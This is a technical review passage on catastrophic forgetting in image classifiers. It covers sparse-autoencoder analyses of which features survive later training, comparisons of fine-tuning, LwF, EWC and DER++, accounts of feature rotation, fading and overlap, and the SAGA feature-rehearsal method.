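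Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found in *Heads collapse, features stay* that replaying even a small buffer of stored pictures kept old classes linearly separable in the features, but the last layer needed a far larger buffer to classify them correctly. The stored pictures of a class cluster so tightly in feature space that many different boundaries separate them perfectly from other classes, and most of those boundaries separate the class's other pictures poorly. The gap between the features and the last layer was smaller when the model was given the task each picture came from.

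### Sparse autoencoders as a list of concepts

Testing whether a network can still separate ducks from geese doesn't show which of its features survived. Filus and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of features from a long list. An encoder turns the activity into feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and allows only a few features to be active at once.

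Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The autoencoder might learn that "red" adds (1, 0) to them, "furry" adds (0, 1) and "wheels" adds (0.7, 0.7). It could represent the activity (1.4, 1.4) as red and furry at strength 1.4 each, but training favors wheels at strength 2 because that uses only one feature. There can therefore be more features than outputs. Filus and colleagues used twice as many features as outputs and allowed about ten to be active per picture. The features are stand-ins for concepts, since they have no names until someone looks at the pictures that activate them.

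The procedure for a task *t* has six steps:

1. Train the network on task *t*, then train an autoencoder on its activity for that task's pictures and freeze the autoencoder.
2. List the active features. A feature counts as active if its strength exceeds its average on the training pictures for at least 5% of the pictures.
3. Train the network on one or more later tasks.
4. Run the pictures of task *t* through the changed network and the old autoencoder, and count the listed features that are no longer active.
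5. Fit a linear map from the new activity to the old activity on the same pictures, apply it before the autoencoder, and count again.
6. For the features that disappeared in step 4, train a linear classifier on the new activity to predict which pictures originally activated each one.

In the example, suppose later training swaps the two outputs. A furry object that used to give (0, 3) now gives (3, 0), which the old autoencoder decodes as red. "Furry" seems to have disappeared, but a linear map that swaps the outputs back restores it. "Wheels" doesn't need the map, because a swap leaves (0.7, 0.7) unchanged. But if red and furry objects both gave (3, 0), no map could separate them.

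The five outcomes follow from these tests. The last three are subdivisions of "seemingly deleted".

| Outcome | Active without the map | Active with the map | Predictable by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Yes | – | – |
| Seemingly deleted | No | – | – |
| Recovered | No | Yes | – |
| Decodable | No | No | Yes, F1 above 0 |
| Lost | No | No | No, F1 of 0 |

### What survived under four methods

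Filus and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, split into two tasks, and on Tiny ImageNet, split into either two or ten. They compared plain fine-tuning, learning without forgetting (LwF), elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and DER++, the replay method that also stores old scores. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the network is told which task each picture comes from.

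| Method | Task 1, just after learning it | Task 1, after task 2 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 93.3 | 66.9 | 96.4 |
| EWC | 72.3 | 46.1 | 89.0 |
| DER++ | 93.4 | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| LwF | 91.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 |

DER++ reduced the share of features that seemed deleted, but that share still grew over ten tasks. The linear map recovered more of these features under LwF than under DER++. After one further task, linear classifiers could also predict the missing features better under LwF and EWC than under DER++ and fine-tuning. Over ten tasks, they predicted the features almost equally well throughout under LwF, but got worse under DER++ and fine-tuning.

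A classifier's features and its answers can therefore change in different ways. EWC lost 26 points on the first CIFAR-10 task, as much as fine-tuning, but its missing features were easier to predict than fine-tuning's. On ten tasks of Tiny ImageNet, DER++ had the best accuracy, while LwF was less accurate but performed more evenly across tasks. Filus and colleagues suggest that DER++ mainly preserves the outputs, while LwF and EWC mainly preserve the internal organisation.

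Filus and colleagues found the same pattern for classes. They trained a linear classifier on the features just after each task and applied it, unchanged, to the features after later tasks. Without the map, the classifier did better under DER++ than under LwF. With the map, its accuracy under LwF stayed nearly constant through all the later tasks, while under the other three methods the map restored accuracy less fully as tasks accumulated. LwF trains the network to keep giving its old outputs, which are linear functions of the features, so it may allow only feature changes that a linear map can undo.

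A more flexible three-layer map recovered at most three more features than the one-layer map and usually did slightly worse. The overall pattern also held when Filus and colleagues changed the activity threshold, the number of active features and the autoencoder's batch size.

### How much recovery proves

Filus and colleagues found no lost features, but their test made finding one almost impossible. It counted a feature as lost only if F1 was zero, meaning that the classifier never correctly identified a picture with the feature. If 5% of the pictures have the feature, a classifier that assigns it to a random half of all the pictures gets an F1 of about 0.09, which counts as decodable. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 can amount to a loss in practice.

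Their other measure, balanced accuracy, averages the accuracy on pictures with the feature and on pictures without it, and can be much higher than F1. Suppose again that 5% of the pictures have a feature, and a classifier is right about 88% of the pictures in each group. Its balanced accuracy is 0.88, but only 28% of the pictures it selects have the feature, and its F1 is 0.42. One feature in the study, which responded to birds, had almost the same scores after fine-tuning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.44.

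The linear map is a more serious problem because fitting it requires the old pictures and a record of how the old network responded to them, which a continual learner usually no longer has. A learner with a replay buffer could fit the map on the stored pictures, but a map with hundreds of thousands of weights would easily overfit a few hundred of them.

If the new network's features describe photographs well in general, a map trained on the old network's responses can also learn to imitate many of those responses, even when the new network kept nothing specific from the old task. The natural control is a network that never trained on that task. If the map recovered nearly as many features from it, recovery would be weak evidence that the new network remembered the old task.

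Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use this control for the opposite problem, making a network forget one class on purpose. They compare its features with those of ten networks trained from scratch without the class. Several methods reduced accuracy on the class to zero but left features that differed clearly from those of the ten networks. In continual learning, the same comparison would separate what a network remembers about a class from what a similar network would have without ever training on it.

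Lanzillotta and colleagues give a reason to expect the control to matter. In networks trained without replay, they measured how strongly each class's average features point in the directions that separate the current classes. Shortly after a new task began, this measure had dropped to near zero for the old classes, the same level as for classes the network had not yet seen.

The autoencoder's features also represent concepts imperfectly. One feature responded to bison on grass, but also to green plants and water. It seemed deleted after the next task under LwF, but the map restored it: 76 pictures activated it before the task, and 77 did after the map was applied. The nine pictures that activated it most then included one of a girl in a sombrero. Another feature responded to both backpacks and towers. Without true concept labels, like those for the colours and shapes in CLE4EVR, the study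 can measure only whether the network still responds as it did before, and the original response may have mixed several concepts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders can recover known features. They generated activity from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common, even though these autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. One of the three was BatchTopK, the type that Filus and colleagues used. On real language models, autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability.

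The criticism applies only in part, because those autoencoders had 32 times as many features as inputs, which makes the right features harder to find. Filus and colleagues also checked that the images activating each feature resembled one another more than chance would predict, but a comparison with a partly random autoencoder would have been a stricter test. The issue matters less for the linear map, because a map that restores the old activity restores any feature computed from it, meaningful or not.

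### Rotation, fading and overlap

*Lost or Hidden?* counts which features disappear, but not how they change. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as two changes to the direction in which a layer encodes a feature: rotation, which turns it, and scaling, which makes it longer or shorter. Either can leave the feature intact but misread by the next layer. They can also reduce its capacity, a measure of how much of the layer's space the feature has to itself:

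*C*ᵢ = (*φ*ᵢ·*φ*ᵢ)² / sum of (*φ*ᵢ·*φ*ⱼ)² over all features *j*, including *i*

where *φ*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. With only red at (1, 0) and furry at (0, 1), both have a capacity of 1. If furry rotates to (0.6, 0.8), its capacity falls to 1/1.36 = 0.74, because it now overlaps with red. If it then fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41. Fading without overlap leaves capacity at 1, since (0, 0.5) still shares nothing with (1, 0).

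Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can repair a misreading but not a loss of capacity. That is too strong here, since multiplying the second output by 1.25 and ignoring the first recovers furry exactly after the rotation. Adding "wheels" at (0.7, 0.7), however, gives the layer more features than outputs, and no linear reader can then respond to furry while ignoring both of the others. The linear map can therefore undo rotation and moderate fading, but it cannot undo overlap in a layer with more features than outputs, or recover a feature that has faded completely.

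Their analysis also predicts which features later training will damage. In a simple linear model, one step of training on a new task changes the direction of feature *i* on average by

Δ*φ*ᵢ = −*η* (sum of *γ*ⱼΣᵢⱼ over all features *j* − *β*ᵢ) *w*

Here *η* is the step size, *w* is the direction the new task's classifier reads, *γ*ⱼ is how strongly it reads feature *j*, Σᵢⱼ is how much features *i* and *j* occur together in the new pictures, and *β*ᵢ is how well feature *i* predicts the new label. A feature that never occurs in the new task has Σᵢⱼ = 0 and *β*ᵢ = 0, so it doesn't move. The most vulnerable features are those that still occur but now predict something else or nothing. Grass could help tell dogs from trucks in one task, then appear behind both frogs and deer in a later one.

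In simulations where every feature occurred in all five tasks, forgetting was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the features kept their meaning, 0.33 when their meaning reversed and 0.36 when they became irrelevant. When the meaning stayed the same, a newly fitted linear reader lost almost nothing, so nearly all of that forgetting came from misreading features that were still encoded. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026), another simulated study, found that replay training was most likely to lose features that were both weakly encoded and strongly overlapping, while strongly encoded features could survive heavy overlap.

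Masip and colleagues then trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one list of features for all five stages of training and a separate set of directions for each stage. Some of the most important features for the first task, telling dogs from trucks, represented asphalt and grass. When the model was told which task it was doing, its features mainly faded. The researchers also built new classifiers from the changed directions, weighted by each feature's original importance. If the features had only rotated, this should have restored accuracy. It did for the first task but helped only marginally on the others.

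This seems to contradict *Lost or Hidden?*, where a linear map restored most of the accuracy. But Masip and colleagues did not fit their classifiers to the old pictures, so they may have missed information that a fitted map would find. The two studies also used different kinds of network and different numbers of tasks.

When the model had to choose among all the classes without being told the task, overlap mattered more and fading mattered less. Overlap is the change that a linear map may be unable to undo, so the optimistic results from task-incremental tests may not carry over to class-incremental learning. Masip and colleagues call their transformer results preliminary because they come from one small model.

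### Rehearsing features without naming them

If forgetting moves features out of place, a learner could try to hold them in place. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, do this with replayed pictures. After each task they save a snapshot of the replay buffer and train a sparse autoencoder on its features. In one version, the network then replays the pictures and is penalised if the autoencoder's feature strengths change. This is close to concept rehearsal, with unnamed features in place of concepts. Their main method, SAGA, instead calculates the directions to which the autoencoder is most sensitive for each picture. It can then discard the autoencoder and penalise changes only along those directions.

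In the experiments, each dataset was split into ten tasks, the buffer held 500 images, and training started from a pretrained vision transformer. The table gives final accuracy in percent when the model isn't told which task each image comes from. All the methods also replay labels.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 45.6 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| ER-ACE | 63.9 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
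| DER++ | 57.2 | 68.9 | 58.4 |
| Feature strengths, latest snapshot | 71.0 | 64.5 | 53.8 |
| Feature strengths, all snapshots | 78.5 | 72.8 | 59.0 |
| SAGA, all snapshots | 76.0 | 73.7 | 61.6 |

The methods that keep all the snapshots store more than the others, up to nine sets of 500 pictures by the last task. With only the latest snapshot, rehearsing feature strengths did better than DER++ on CIFAR-100 but worse on the other two datasets.

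The autoencoder contributed only part of the gain. When Faber and colleagues replaced its directions with random ones, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.6% to 70.7% on CUB, and hardly changed on ImageNet-R. On CIFAR-100, directions taken from the classifier's own weights reached 77.3%, better than the autoencoder's. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from restraining the features on old pictures, whichever directions are used.

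With a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, SAGA reached 28.5% on CIFAR-100, and DER++ reached 36.3%. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that old classes stay almost as linearly separable in pretrained networks, even with very little replay. SAGA therefore did best where the features were least likely to be erased, so SAGA may mainly keep the features aligned with the last layer.
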